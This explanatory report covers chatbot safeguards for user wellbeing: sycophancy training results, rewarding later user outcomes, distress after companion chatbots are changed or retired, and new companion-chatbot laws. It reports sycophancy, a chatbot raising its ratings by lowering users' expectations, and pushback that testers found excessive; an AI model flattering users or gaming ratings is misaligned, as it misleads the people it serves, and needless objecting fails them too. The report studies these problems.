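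Enforcing honesty makes a chatbot somewhat less warm. In late 2025, Anthropic had its models continue old conversations, some of which had already become sycophantic. Haiku 4.5 changed course appropriately in 37% of these conversations, and Opus 4.5 in only 10%. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back more, which testers sometimes found excessive. It had reduced that tendency in Opus, which still did very well in new conversations. A chatbot that objects to everything isn't honest either, and someone whose partner has just left them may stop talking to it.

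### Training on how people are doing later

PereGRM, MICA, CARE and UKA all learn from judgements of replies or conversations, not from how people fare afterwards. A developer could instead ask users how they are two weeks or three months later, and base the model's reward on their answers.

Developers would find it hard to know which replies to reward. Someone who talks to a chatbot 100 times in three months gives one survey answer at the end, and that answer depends mostly on their job, health and family. Comparing whole versions of a chatbot is more realistic. By the standard formula, detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations takes 15.68 / 0.05², or about 6,300 people per version. If only one in five answered the follow-up survey, the company would need to invite about 31,000 per version, a tiny share of ChatGPT's users. The results could still mislead if people who were doing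 badly were less likely to respond.

Delayed ratings don't remove the problem that Carroll and colleagues identified, because a chatbot can still get high ratings by lowering users' expectations. Scores on validated wellbeing scales and answers to questions about contact with friends would be harder to inflate this way. Even so, developers should keep some measures out of training as an independent check.

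This safeguard would also require users to answer questions about their mental health for a company that may already know a great deal about them, and some would spend three months with the worse version.

Anthropic uses a method that doesn't rely on users' ratings or require waiting for outcomes. It invented relationship problems based on the ways people pressure Claude to agree with them, had Claude write two replies to each, and had another copy of Claude grade the replies against the constitution. Opus 4.7, which was trained on these examples, was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. Other things also changed between the models, so Anthropic can't say how much of the drop came from this training. Anthropic also suggests interviewing users later, because transcripts can't show what they did after a conversation.

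### When a company changes or retires a chatbot

Safeguards may require changing a chatbot that people are attached to, which can hurt them. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study by Julian De Freitas and colleagues of 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two chatbot updates. After Replika, a companion app, removed erotic role-play without warning in February 2023, the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38%. After ChatGPT moved to the reportedly colder GPT-5 in August 2025, a change OpenAI had advertised beforehand, the share rose from 20% to 33%. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts about the loss, 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "suicide".

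In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) identified 30 cases, including both of these updates, in which a company altered or ended a service that people used for companionship. For 19 of them, they compared Reddit posts from the 90 days before the change with those from the two weeks after, using forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to account for wider trends. They labelled the posts with older text classifiers rather than language models.

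After an average disruption, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10.1%, and the odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts rose by 11.5%. If 2% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before, about 2.2% would afterwards. The 95% interval for the change in the odds of suicidal thoughts runs from −1% to +25%, so those odds may not have risen.

What the company took away seems to matter more. The odds of suicidal expression were 46% higher right after changes that removed or restricted something users relied on for the relationship, such as the model itself or romantic conversation, than after other changes, allowing for earlier levels. Loneliness rose more, with 49% higher odds, when the company offered no practical help with the transition. That gap then shrank by about 3.8% a day, and at that pace it would close in ten or eleven days.

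These results come from people who post about chatbots on Reddit, and upset users may post more after a change. For most kinds of disruption, Do and colleagues also included only cases with a documented negative reaction, which skews the sample towards the worst ones. The studies also don't show that personalisation caused the grief. GPT-5's manner was colder for everyone, and people can miss a style that was never tailored to them.

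Still, the findings suggest some inexpensive precautions. A company can announce what will change and when, let people export their conversations, and keep the old version available for a while. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which people, especially the most attached, felt less loss if they were warned before an AI interaction ended. Companies gave adequate notice in only 10 of the 30 disruptions, and practical help such as an export tool in only 8.

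Keeping the old version available isn't always right. Half of the disruptions had safety or legal reasons, and when the old model is harmful, as with the flattering GPT-4o update, keeping it available prolongs the harm. Limiting memory can also hurt users. When the companion app Chai experimented with showing users only their last 14 days of chat, they objected that they went back to older conversations to continue them.

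Developers could also plan from the start for how a user's relationship with a chatbot might end. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, point out that these relationships have no natural endpoint and that some users feel guilty about leaving. They mention the Tamagotchi, a 1990s virtual pet that distressed children when it died of neglect. Some Tamagotchis that were well cared for instead grew up, found a partner and moved away. Whether a support chatbot could end a relationship as gently is untested.

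### What the law requires

Lawmakers have started to regulate chatbots that form relationships with users, and some of the new rules apply because the chatbot adapts.

| Rules | Status | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Tell users it is an AI if they could be misled; have a protocol for suicidal thoughts; remind known minors to take a break every three hours |
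| New York's AI companion law | In force since November 2025 | Detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services; remind users at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a human |
| China's rules on human-like interactive AI | Draft published in December 2025 | Assess users' emotions and dependence, and intervene when they are extreme; prompt a break after two hours; don't aim to replace social contact |

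New York defines an AI companion as a system that retains information from earlier sessions to personalise the conversation, asks emotional questions without being prompted, and sustains a dialogue about personal matters. A chatbot that keeps no information between sessions could therefore fall outside the law, even if its responses are warm. California's definition covers chatbots that give adaptive, human-like responses, can meet social needs and can sustain a relationship over many interactions, but it is less specific about how they do this.

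Of the two states' laws, only California's requires regular reporting. From July 2027, companies must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how often they referred users to crisis services and what protocols they follow, and they must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts. The law also lets people harmed by a violation sue. Neither state's law requires companies to measure dependence or show that users are better off.

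None of the three sets of rules requires a company to compare its chatbot with a version that doesn't adapt. China's draft comes closest, because it would require companies to estimate how dependent their users are, but even an accurate estimate wouldn't show whether personalisation had caused the dependence. Any final rules could also differ from the draft.
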